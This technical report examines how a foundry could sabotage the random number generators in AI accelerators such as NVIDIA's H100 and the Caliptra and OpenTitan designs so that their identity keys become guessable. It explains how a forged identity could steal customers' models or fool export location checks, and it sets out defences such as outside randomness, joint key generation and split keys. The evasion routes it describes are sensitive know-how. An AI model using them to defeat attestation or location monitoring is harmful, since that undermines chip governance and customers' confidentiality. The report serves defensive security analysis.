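To turn a guess into a key, the foundry also needs every other input to the calculation. Caliptra stores the secret in scrambled form and unscrambles it with an obfuscation key inside the hardware. The specification's list of threats describes this key as a class key written into the hardware design. If so, every chip of that type has the same key in its circuitry, and the foundry could probably read it from the layout. But the same list also includes it among the secrets unique to each die. A chip maker could stop the foundry from calculating candidate keys by giving each chip its own obfuscation key and keeping those keys from the foundry.

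The chip's owner can later add up to 256 bits of randomness, but these affect only a second key, which the original identity key endorses. The original key cannot be replaced, so a chip that starts with a guessable one keeps it permanently.

Caliptra's open design does not include the physical noise source. A presentation by CHIPS Alliance (2025) shows the noise source and the fuses in a wrapper around the shared core. The specification excludes analog circuits, integration with the foundry's own components, and testing after manufacture. Anyone can read Caliptra's digital logic, but they would learn little from it about the noise circuit in a particular product or the masks the foundry used.

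### OpenTitan

In the published design of OpenTitan, which is a security chip and not an AI accelerator, the factory gives each chip a unique 256-bit identifier early in manufacturing, for example while the chips are still on the wafer. OpenTitan uses the identifier to track chips through production and also mixes it into the identity key, which would change the attack.

Like the serial numbers discussed earlier, the identifier hides repeated secrets but means the foundry has to search for each chip's key separately. The foundry would probably know the identifiers, since their purpose is to track chips through the factory.

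OpenTitan entrusts neither the chip's secrets nor the provisioning appliance's signing keys to the foundry or the packaging contractor. When the chip changes owners, its creator supplies another secret, and OpenTitan derives a separate set of keys for the new owner from that secret and the original root key. The added secret protects the owner's keys but does not change the original identity.

### NVIDIA, AMD and Google

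According to NVIDIA, each H100 has its own 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair. The private key is in the chip's fuses, and NVIDIA keeps the public key to make the certificate. This description fits equally well whether the chip generates the key and writes it into its own fuses or a factory server generates the key and sends it to the chip.

Other NVIDIA documents give conflicting hints about whether each chip makes its own identity key. NVIDIA writes in its documentation for GB200 switch systems that identity keys are "only known to and accessible by the attesting entities themselves", which is easiest to guarantee if each component makes its own key. But an NVIDIA patent by Huang, Chou and Woo (2019), *Secure provisioning of semiconductor chips in untrusted manufacturing factories*, describes a chip whose start-up memory contains secret provisioning keys, which would let a server send it encrypted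 secrets. The patent shows that NVIDIA has thought about untrusted factories, but not that its AI processors use this method.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) used patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages to reconstruct how the H100's protections work, because NVIDIA has not published full specifications. They report that the identity key is written into the chip's fuses during manufacturing and that only one security processor on the chip can read it. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. The measurements add no secret randomness, because they are hashes of software that NVIDIA distributes.

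The newer Blackwell processors also rely on a key fused onto the GPU, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

For AMD and Google, the best clue is their commitment to Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance lists AMD's server products and the cloud chips that Google and Microsoft design for themselves as committed users. Google's AI accelerators would fit that description, but the list does not name individual products or identify each chip's source of randomness. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a presentation by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues at Google and Microsoft, gives guidance meant to suit any vendor, so it does not show which source these chips use either.

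For an industry conference in October 2026, CHIPS Alliance announced sessions on device identity, secure key distribution and certificate refresh, with speakers from AMD, Google and NVIDIA.

### The conditions for a successful attack

The foundry can guess and use an identity key only if every condition in the table below holds. "Documented" means a public document describes the condition. "Plausible" means published research or the design suggests it, but nobody has demonstrated it on that design. "Unknown" means the documents discussed above do not show whether it holds.

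| Condition | Caliptra | OpenTitan | NVIDIA H100 and Blackwell | AMD | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The on-chip generator supplies the secret | Documented as an option | Documented as an option | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The foundry can find and alter the generator | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| The altered chip passes its tests | Plausible | Plausible | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
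| Nothing the foundry doesn't know enters the key | Plausible for the original key | Plausible for the original key | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The foundry can see the public key | Documented | Documented | Documented | Plausible | Plausible |
| Verifiers accept the guessed key | Documented for the original key | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

**Finding and altering the generator.** An open design makes the generator easier for a foundry to find. CHIPS Alliance expects chip makers to use Caliptra's code unchanged, so a foundry can study the digital logic before it receives a layout. The open design also helps an examiner. Caliptra covers about a quarter of a square millimetre in a modern process. Photographing that area would take about nine hours at the speed of the 28-nanometre imaging test described earlier, although imaging a chip made in a newer process would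 probably take longer, and the pictures would not show dopants.

Whether a foundry could alter the generator is less certain than whether it could find it, because nobody has shown that the dopant attack works on the fin-shaped transistors in current AI processors.

The alteration must also leave few enough possibilities for the whole secret that the foundry can guess it. Caliptra requests 512 bits, which a generator like Intel's would deliver as four 128-bit outputs. If all four came from one seed, as they would right after power-up, the dopant attack would leave only n unpredictable bits in the whole secret. If the generator reseeded before each output, the secret would have 4n unpredictable bits. At n = 32, that is 128 bits, too many for the foundry to guess. Caliptra does not use Intel's generator, so a saboteur would have to repeat this analysis for the generator actually in the chip.

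Caliptra's specification provides for known-answer tests, which would catch registers held at constant values if they covered the generator's DRBG and compared its full output. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) lists cryptography at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US certification standard, for NVIDIA's Hopper processors, which include the H100. Like other certificates, a FIPS 140-3 certificate does not rule out a later change to a mask.

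An H100's certificate contains its public key. Customers need the certificate to check that the GPU is genuine, so NVIDIA lets them read it with a standard command-line tool. A foundry could collect certificates without physical access to the chips, either by renting GPUs from cloud companies or by getting the certificates from somebody who operates a data centre.

**Getting the key accepted**

Gu and colleagues describe how software checks an H100. The software follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and queries an NVIDIA server to see whether any of them has been revoked. It then checks the signature on the GPU's report and compares the report's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

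Someone who guessed the identity key could probably pass all these checks. They could copy the GPU's genuine identity certificate, which nobody would have revoked, and use the guessed key to certify their own attestation key. They could then use the attestation key to sign a report containing the values the software checks for.

The Caliptra specification likewise assumes that an attacker who has obtained the chip's secret can impersonate the chip and create a complete set of keys beneath its identity. If the owner has already added randomness and registered the second key, the attacker cannot derive that key. But the owner must also avoid registering a forged key at the start, since the attacker can use the original identity key to vouch for it.

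Extra certificates do not protect a device whose identity key is predictable. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, describes devices whose identity several organizations certify independently. If they all certify the same public key, anyone who guesses the matching private key can use all of the certificates.

### If a server makes NVIDIA's keys

If a factory server generates the H100's identity key, a foundry cannot make the key predictable by weakening the GPU's random number generator. But the GPU's signatures might still reveal the key.

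With many elliptic-curve signature schemes, as with DSA, anyone who learns the secret number k used to make a signature can calculate the private key. The H100 uses its identity key to sign the certificate for its attestation key, and customers can read that certificate. If the GPU took k from a sabotaged generator, the foundry could try each possible k, find the one that matches the signature, and calculate the identity key. Some implementations avoid this risk by computing k from the private key and the message, without fresh randomness. NVIDIA's method is unknown.

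A weak generator could also expose customers' data directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU and the software on the main processor agree on an encryption key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each side contributes a secret number. An attacker who can guess either number can calculate the key. If a sabotaged generator produced the GPU's number, someone who had recorded the exchange and the encrypted traffic could decrypt the traffic later.

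A buyer who learns that a server made the identity key should therefore still ask where the GPU gets randomness for signatures and encryption.

### A key made once, in the factory

A Caliptra chip leaves its manufacturing state before it goes into use. Its states only move forward, and the factory locks the fuses that hold the secret, so nobody can later return a finished chip to the manufacturing state and have it make its key again.

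A test on a finished chip therefore examines the generator under different conditions from those in which it made the key. A generator that failed only in the manufacturing state, or only at a particular temperature or voltage, could pass every later test.

But the foundry may not control those conditions. Caliptra's provisioning guide describes the whole sequence as if it took place at final test, although chip makers may choose another stage. If a separate contractor does the final testing, that contractor decides how warm the chip is when it makes its key and how soon after power-up it does so. A foundry that relied on heat as a trigger would then need the contractor's help, or the chip would have to be hot enough by chance.

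A good test result from a finished chip makes a permanent alteration of the generator less likely, but it does not show that the generator was working properly when the chip made its key. To learn about the keys already in use, a buyer would need records or unfinished samples from the same production run.

### What somebody could do with a forged identity

The most immediate use of a predictable identity key is to steal data and AI models. NVIDIA sells confidential computing, which is meant to let customers run AI work on a rented machine without trusting the company that operates it. The customer's software first checks the GPU, then sets up an encrypted connection and sends the model and data. An operator with the GPU's identity key could answer the check in the GPU's place and read everything the customer sends.

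The attacker would need the key and control of the machine, so a foundry would have to work with a cloud operator or with someone who had broken into the operator's systems. Gu and colleagues already assume in their threat model that an attacker may control the host machine, because the system is meant to protect customers from the machine's operator. That protection fails if the operator can also impersonate the GPU.

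A forged identity could also defeat checks on where AI chips are. Governments that restrict exports of these chips want to know whether buyers have moved them to a forbidden country. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

According to Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, current methods of monitoring chip location send signals to a chip and rely on a key stored on it. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random message, and the chip signs the message and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, whoever signed it can be at most about

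100 × t kilometres

from the server. A reply within two milliseconds therefore puts the signer within 200 kilometres.

This calculation gives the location of the key, which may not be the location of the chip. Somebody with a copy of the key could ship the accelerator abroad and leave an ordinary computer at the approved site to answer the messages. One computer could answer for thousands of accelerators, because signing a short message takes little computation.

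*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's existing attestation does not check a GPU's location, and proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in its memory timing. Tee and Happel also propose replacing keys with hardware fingerprints, and their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests. A guessed key would not be enough to defeat either method, but small tests cannot show how well fingerprints would distinguish millions of chips or resist deliberate imitation.

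Tee and Happel's assessment concerns attackers who extract the key from a chip in their possession. A foundry that could guess keys would create the same consequences for location checks without needing access to the chips. It could also supply keys for an entire product line, while attackers who extract keys must succeed on each chip separately.

If a government required signed reports about how companies use their accelerators, a data-centre operator with a forged key could block the real reports and sign false ones showing less computing time or a different type of work. The forged key would not let the operator run unapproved firmware on the real GPU, which still checks NVIDIA's signature before it runs anything. An inspector could also compare the reports with the building's electricity use or visit the site.

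A forged identity also does not create computing power. It can hide where real accelerators are or what they are doing, and it can make other hardware look genuine, but a buyer who expects H100 performance will notice if a slower machine does the work.

Discovering the sabotage would cause further damage. NVIDIA can revoke a GPU's certificate, but if a changed mask had affected a whole product line, nobody could trust any of that line's certificates, and NVIDIA would have to revoke them all. Genuine customers could then no longer use confidential computing, and officials enforcing any export rule that relied on the certificates could no longer use them to tell real chips from impostors.

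### Why a saboteur might choose another method

The attack makes little commercial sense for a foundry acting on its own. Its business depends on customers who entrust it with their designs, and one confirmed case of sabotage could drive them away. Every altered chip it sold would also be evidence that any customer could examine under a microscope years later. The benefits would go mainly to others, such as an intelligence agency or a company that smuggles chips.

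A government is therefore more likely to instigate the sabotage, by pressuring the foundry or recruiting people inside it. The weakened cipher machines and RSA's reported deal with the NSA suggest that fear of commercial ruin has not always deterred companies from such arrangements.

The number of people involved also matters. Suppose each of k insiders has the same probability p of revealing the secret in any year, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret for t years is

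(1 − p)^(kt)

If each insider has a 1% chance of revealing the secret in any year, three insiders have about a 74% chance of keeping it for ten years, but twenty have only about a 13% chance. The 1% is made up, but the comparison shows why a saboteur would want a small group.

Dorschel and colleagues noted that replacing cells might take only one person inside the foundry, but a dopant change often takes more than one. The operation also needs people to understand the generator, calculate values that pass the tests and later search for the keys. Most of them could work outside the foundry, but they would still know about the sabotage.

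A saboteur might avoid these difficulties by attacking another part of the system:

- **Copying secrets in the factory.** If a server supplies the secret, anyone who controls the server or its connection to the chip may be able to copy it. The Caliptra specification tells chip makers to consider whether the components that inject the secret could leak it, or give several chips the same one.
- **Getting a certificate for a fake chip.** With Caliptra 1.0 alone, an attacker positioned between the chip and the certifying system could submit a certificate request of their own. The attacker would then have a genuine certificate for a key they already knew. Caliptra 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests.
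- **Stealing a signing key.** For its switch trays, NVIDIA uses a separate certifying authority at each manufacturing facility. A thief who obtained the signing key of such an authority could certify any number of invented devices. NVIDIA could revoke that authority's certificate, or notice devices that it had never made.
- **Extracting keys from finished chips.** This requires laboratory work on each chip and may destroy some of them. Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks outside the threats that NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to stop.

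None of these methods requires changing the foundry's masks, and most could begin after a saboteur knew which chips were worth attacking. Sabotaging the generator, by contrast, has to happen before production starts, when nobody can be sure that governments or customers will rely on the chips' identities.

Copying secrets requires access to the factory for as long as production continues, and the thief has to remove and store a record for every chip. A mask has to be altered only once to affect every chip later made with it. This could also work on chips that generate their own secrets and never release them, a design that protects against a dishonest server. A smuggler with a few hundred GPUs would probably do better to extract their keys. Sabotaging the generator makes more sense for a government that wants to be able to impersonate any chip in a product line for years.

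## Ways to get a sound key from a generator that may be sabotaged

A buyer may never be sure that the foundry didn't tamper with a chip's generator. The chip's identity key can still be sound if some of the randomness used to make it comes from another source, or if the chip holds only part of the key.

### Mixing in outside randomness

Suppose the chip's generator supplies a string x, an outside party supplies a 256-bit string y, and the chip calculates its secret as

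K = H(x, y)

where H is a cryptographic hash function. At worst, the foundry knows x exactly. K then depends only on y, and the foundry has to try up to 2^256 values of y, assuming there is no shortcut through the hash. If instead the foundry knows y but the generator is sound, it has to guess x. One good input is therefore enough, provided that it stays secret and does not depend on the other input.

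Exclusive or (XOR), which combines two strings x and y bit by bit, needs no assumption about a hash. Whatever x is, each possible result comes from exactly one y, so a uniformly random y gives a uniformly random result. But a contributor who sees x before supplying y can force any result K* by supplying x ⊕ K*.

A hash prevents such complete control, but the last contributor can still influence the result. On the cr.yp.to blog (2014), Bernstein describes a malicious source that can read the other inputs, x and y, before it adds its own string z. It picks a random z, calculates the hash H(x, y, z), and tries again until the result starts with four zero bits, which takes 16 tries on average. To hide the pattern, it can instead aim for four bits that look random but that the attacker can calculate with a secret key.

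Each further bit that the source controls doubles the number of hashes it must try, so a source with time for a million hashes could control about 20 bits. Computing a private key on a 255-bit curve from its public key would then take about 2^117 steps instead of about 2^127, which is still too many to be feasible. Signatures are more vulnerable, because an attacker who can predict just the first four bits of the secret number k in each DSA or elliptic-curve DSA (ECDSA) signature can compute the private key from a fairly small number of signatures.

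Bernstein recommends reading the most suspect source first, so that its output cannot depend on the others, and using a slow hash, so that a malicious source needs more time to test each possible output. A chip can follow the first recommendation by drawing its own bits before the outside ones arrive. A generator sabotaged only by changing its dopants could not carry out the attack, because it has no circuit that reads the other input and calculates hashes.

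The chip's maker now has to trust the outside party to choose y well and keep it secret. The outside party also has to trust the chip to use y, because that party sees only the public key, which looks just as random if the chip has ignored y.

### Joint key generation

If a chip and an outside server generate a key together, anyone can check that the chip used the server's random bits. *Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and colleagues, 2013) proposed this as a remedy for the weak keys that the internet surveys had found. A device fetches random values from a server, called the entropy authority, and uses them to generate its key. It then gives the server a zero-knowledge proof that it used the values, which doesn't reveal the key, and the server signs the public key. On a $70 home router, generating a key this way took 2.1 times as long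 as usual for RSA and 4.4 times as long for ECDSA.

The scheme needs one exchange that the attacker cannot observe. If a device has no randomness of its own, anyone who records what it receives can repeat its calculations and get the same key. Encrypting the exchange does not help if the chip's sabotaged generator also chooses the encryption key. The outside bits should therefore reach the chip over a direct connection in a building that the foundry does not control.

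Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues also considered a database that would make a device generate another key whenever its new key matched an existing one. They rejected it because the keys would all be different but just as easy to guess.

Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2018), in *True2F*, developed a faster exchange for USB security tokens, small devices that sign a challenge when their owner logs in to a website. The outside party is the owner's web browser. As before, g is a fixed public element of a group, and a private key x has the public key g^x. The exchange has four steps:

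1. The browser picks a random number v and sends the token a commitment to it, which is a hash of v and another random number. The token cannot work out v from the hash, and the browser can no longer change v.
2. The token picks its own random number v′ and sends g^v′.
3. The browser reveals v and calculates the public key X = g^v′ · g^v.
4. The token checks v against the commitment and sets its private key to x = v + v′.

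The token must choose v′ before it receives v. Otherwise, it could pick a private key x* that the foundry already knew and set v′ = x* − v. If the token ignored v and kept a different private key, its signatures would fail to verify against X, which the browser calculated itself.

Dauterman and colleagues prove that an honest browser gets an almost perfectly uniform public key however the token misbehaves, as long as it completes the exchange. They also prove that the browser learns nothing about an honest token's private key beyond what the public key reveals. Both proofs treat the hash as an ideal random function.

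A uniformly random key can still be guessable. If v′ has only 32 unpredictable bits, anyone who knows v can find x in at most 2^32 tries, so the browser's owner has to keep v secret from the foundry. An attacker needs to compromise both the token and the computer, whereas with an ordinary token, compromising the token is enough.

A chip maker could use the same exchange, with the factory's provisioning appliance in place of the browser. The appliance would certify only the public key that it had calculated itself. The chip maker would then have to trust the appliance to erase v. To reduce that risk, several appliances run by different organizations could each contribute a number, and only one of the organizations would need to be honest.

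### Checking the signatures too

A token with a good key could still leak it through its signatures, so True2F's browser supervises those too. The browser and the token generate the secret number k for each ECDSA signature with the same four steps. The token learns k, while the browser learns only g^k. The browser then calculates a value from the finished signature and rejects the signature unless that value is g^k or its inverse. Every ECDSA signature also has a second valid form, and the token could leak a bit by choosing between the two, so the browser picks one at random.

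Dauterman and colleagues tested True2F on a token that Google employees used, with new firmware but no new hardware. The supervised signature more than doubled the token's own working time, but a user would hardly notice:

| Operation | Ordinary token | True2F |
|---|---|---|
| Registering with a website | 64 ms | 109 ms |
| Logging in (token and local software) | 23 ms | 57 ms |
| Logging in (complete browser request) | 147 ms | 171 ms |

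A sabotaged token can still leak secrets by varying how long it takes to answer or by using a hidden radio. It can also reveal them to a thief who sends it a special input. If it fails to answer at a chosen moment during T uses, it can leak about log₂(T + 1) bits, or about 10 bits over 1,000 uses. Dauterman and colleagues therefore advise throwing away any token that fails even once.

An accelerator would be much harder to supervise than a token. A token produces only keys, signatures and a counter, all of which the browser can check. An accelerator also sends out large amounts of data that no simple checker can predict, and an altered one could hide a key in that data.

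### Splitting the key among several chips

A key that no single chip holds is harder to leak. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, built a signing device called Myst from 120 smart cards, arranged in groups of three cards from different manufacturers. The cards in a group generate a key together:

1. Each card picks a secret share xᵢ and calculates its public counterpart Yᵢ = xᵢG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve.
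2. The cards exchange hashes of their Yᵢ.
3. When every card has all the hashes, they reveal the Yᵢ and check them.
4. The sum of the Yᵢ is the public key. The private key is the sum of the xᵢ, but no card ever calculates it.

The hashes stop a malicious card from reading the other cards' values and then choosing its own so that the total is a key it holds. If one card follows the protocol and its generator is sound, its share keeps the whole private key unpredictable, even if the foundry knows the other two shares.

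The cards can sign without assembling the key. In the scheme Myst uses, a variant of Schnorr signatures, each card has a secret number rᵢ and receives the same message-dependent number e. It returns rᵢ − xᵢe, and the computer in charge adds up the answers:

Σ(rᵢ − xᵢe) = r − xe

The result is what a single chip with the private key x and the secret number r would have produced.

Generating a key with three cards took 303 milliseconds longer than with one, and each extra card added about 90 milliseconds. Decryption took 119 milliseconds and signing about 517. Using more cards added less than 1% to these times, because the cards work in parallel. The signing time excludes a 169-millisecond step that the device can do in advance. With all 40 groups working, Myst made 77 signatures a second.

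Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of k chips is sound as

1 − p^k

where p is the probability that any one chip is bad. If p is 1%, three chips fail together only once in a million cases. But the formula assumes that the chips fail independently. If there were a 0.1% chance that one government had compromised all three suppliers, that risk alone would be a thousand times larger. Three brands of chip from the same foundry would offer hardly any protection against that foundry.

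The buyer must also trust whoever chooses the chips and loads their software. Any one card can stop its group from signing, although dividing the key differently would let a group sign without some of its cards.

The security proof for signing is weak for a device that signs often. It shows that somebody who can forge a signature with probability ε could also solve a hard mathematical problem, with probability at least about

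ε²/q_H^(q_S + 1)

Here q_H is the number of hashes the forger computes, and q_S is the number of genuine signatures the forger obtains. With 2^60 hashes and three signatures, the bound is ε²/2^240, which is far too small to be reassuring. An accelerator that signs reports for years would need a signing scheme with a better proof.

A manufacturer could divide an accelerator's identity key between the accelerator and a small security chip from another foundry. A remote attacker who guessed the accelerator's share would still lack the security chip's share. But the attacker may be the data-centre operator, who has the security chip on site. An operator who got the accelerator's share from the foundry could ship the accelerator abroad, leave the security chip at an approved location, and still produce valid signatures there.

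### Several generators

A manufacturer can combine random bits from several generators instead of splitting the key. Myst offers this as a separate service. Each card encrypts its random string for the computer that requested it, and the computer decrypts the strings, combines them, and hashes the result. Because the cards cannot read each other's strings, none can use Bernstein's trick of trying new strings until the result favors the attacker. Mavroudis and colleagues found that the time this takes does not grow with the number of cards.

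The generators have to come from different factories. Adding a second noise source to the accelerator would protect against an accidental fault in the first, but not against sabotage, because the same foundry would make both.

This arrangement puts all the trust in the computer that combines the strings, because that computer has access to the final result. It suits a provisioning appliance, which could use generators from several suppliers to choose the outside bits for each accelerator. It does not protect those bits once they are inside the accelerator.

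### Generators that certify their own noise

Some quantum generators can detect certain kinds of sabotage while they run. In June 2026, the National University of Singapore announced a chip that does not rely on its light detector being free of sabotage. *Self-testing quantum randomness expansion on an integrated photonic chip*, a 2024 preprint by Zhang, Primaatmaja and colleagues, had described the chip.

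The chip splits laser light into a strong reference beam and a very faint signal, and gives the signal one of four known phases. A detector measures the signal against the reference. Quantum noise makes each result unpredictable, but theory predicts how often each result should occur for each phase. A processor scores the results of about 12% of rounds, chosen at random, and the other rounds supply the randomness. If the scores differ too much from the prediction, the processor discards the whole run. Otherwise it compresses the results into random bits.

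The guarantee takes account of a sabotaged detector that occasionally passes by luck. Let p be the probability that a run passes, and Δ the distance between its output and ideal randomness, given everything the attacker knows. A distance of 0 means that the output is perfect. Zhang and colleagues prove that

pΔ ≤ 10^−6

so a detector that makes the output predictable will almost never pass.

The detector had an efficiency of 69.1%, just above the minimum of about 67%. A run of 30 billion rounds produced 15.33 million more random bits than it used. NUS CDE (2026), the university's engineering college, reports a speed of 64 bits a second and projects 68 million bits a second with better light sensors. At 64 bits a second, the chip would output enough bits for a 256-bit seed in four seconds, but it must run longer because the statistical check needs a very large number of rounds.

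For a chip from an untrusted foundry, the assumptions are a bigger problem than the speed. The proof assumes that the light source, the processor and a supply of private random bits are trustworthy. But the foundry makes the circuit that prepares the light, and in a fully integrated product it could make the processor too. It could then set the registers that receive the detector's output to constant values, as in the 2013 attack, without altering the detector. If an accelerator already had trustworthy private bits, it could make its identity key directly from them.

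The experiment did not meet every condition of the proof either. It took its settings from a pseudorandom sequence of length 100 instead of private random bits, and the laser, amplifier and oscilloscope were separate from the chip. It shows that the optical parts can reach the required scores, but it does not show that the bits were unpredictable to an attacker.

An experiment at ETH Zurich relies on weaker assumptions. According to CyberInsider, two superconducting chips 30 metres apart measured linked quantum states too quickly for any signal to pass between them. The researchers deliberately used an imperfect generator to choose the measurements, and Nanowerk (2026) reports that they obtained certified randomness this way. The apparatus needs a 30-metre link cooled to very low temperatures, so it could supply random numbers to a provisioning appliance but could not be built into an accelerator.

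### Replacing the factory key after delivery

A chip's owner can also add secret bits after delivery, when the foundry no longer has access to the chip. In Caliptra, the 256 bits that feed the second key are stored in four slots of one-time-programmable fuses, and programming a slot changes that key at the next restart. CHIPS Alliance designed this feature for cases in which an attacker obtained the factory secret before the chip arrived, and a foundry that can guess the secret has the same advantage.

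The attacker could use the factory key to vouch for a forged replacement, so the owner should register the new key over a direct connection, not a network, and accept only that key from then on.

The added bits must not come from the chip's own generator. If the same sabotaged generator filled all the slots, again with only 32 unpredictable bits, the foundry could guess the bits in two stages instead of all 64 at once. It could find the factory secret from the original public key in 2^32 tries, then the added bits from the new public key in another 2^32. The total is 2^33 tries, which would take less than two and a half hours at a million tries a second.

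Several other weaknesses remain:

- The fuses work only once, so a second-hand buyer may find no free slots.
- There is no general service for revoking the new keys, so owners have to keep their own lists of valid ones.
- Somebody who reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example while the chip is away for repair, gets the added bits as well.

Re-keying protects an honest owner, but not an inspector who suspects the owner. An owner who chose the added bits could calculate the new key with help from the foundry. For a location check, the inspector would have to supply the bits, keep them secret from the owner, and register the new key in person.

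### How an altered chip can leak a good key

Randomness from outside the chip makes a key hard to guess, but the chip still has to use the key, and an altered chip can leak it. The simplest leak requires no extra circuit. If the sabotaged generator supplies a guessable k, the secret random number used in an ECDSA signature, an attacker can compute the private key from that signature.

Calculating k from a secret and the message, as EdDSA does, protects a chip whose only fault is a bad generator. It does not stop a foundry that has altered the signing circuit, because the circuit could calculate k from the message and a constant that the foundry knows. Signing the same message twice would not reveal the change, since the two signatures would still match. True2F's supervised signatures would prevent this attack, because the browser contributes to k and checks the result.

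A malicious source can also leak secrets through new public keys. Bernstein points out that it can control the lowest bit of each public key by generating keys until one has the right bit, which takes two tries on average. An accelerator that made a new key for every encrypted connection could reveal a 384-bit identity key in 384 connections. If it encrypted the leaked bits first, nobody but the attacker would notice the pattern.

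Except for the guessable k, the foundry could not create these leaks just by making a few registers constant. It would have to change or add to the chip's logic, which would give an examiner with a microscope more to find, especially if the designer has used only cells that look different from one another.

### One accelerator with and without outside bits

If a sabotaged generator leaves 32 unpredictable bits in the secret behind an accelerator's identity key, the foundry can find the key in at most 72 minutes at a million tries a second, even if the key is on a 384-bit elliptic curve.

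Now a provisioning appliance adds 256 secret random bits, and the chip hashes both strings together. The foundry faces 2^(32+256) = 2^288 combinations. It would do better to ignore the generator and compute the private key from the public key, which takes about 2^192 steps on this curve. At 10^12 steps a second, that is about 2 × 10^38 years. The added bits have made the generator irrelevant to the strength of the key, but only while they remain secret and the chip uses them:

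| Situation | Cheapest attack | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | Guess 32 bits | Up to 72 minutes at 10^6 tries a second |
| 256 secret outside bits added | Compute the private key from the public key | About 2 × 10^38 years at 10^12 steps a second |
| Outside bits added, but the foundry obtains them | Guess 32 bits | Up to 72 minutes at 10^6 tries a second |
| Outside bits added, but the chip ignores them | Guess 32 bits | Up to 72 minutes at 10^6 tries a second |
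| Outside bits secret, but k in each signature has only 32 unpredictable bits | Guess k from one signature | Up to 72 minutes at 10^6 tries a second |

Joint key generation would expose a chip that ignored the outside bits, and supervised signatures would fix the weak k. Keeping the outside bits secret from the foundry depends on the people who run the appliance.

The outside bits would also hide the sabotage from anyone comparing public keys, because the keys would practically never repeat. The generator would still supply weak numbers for encryption, so the manufacturer would have to test the generator separately.
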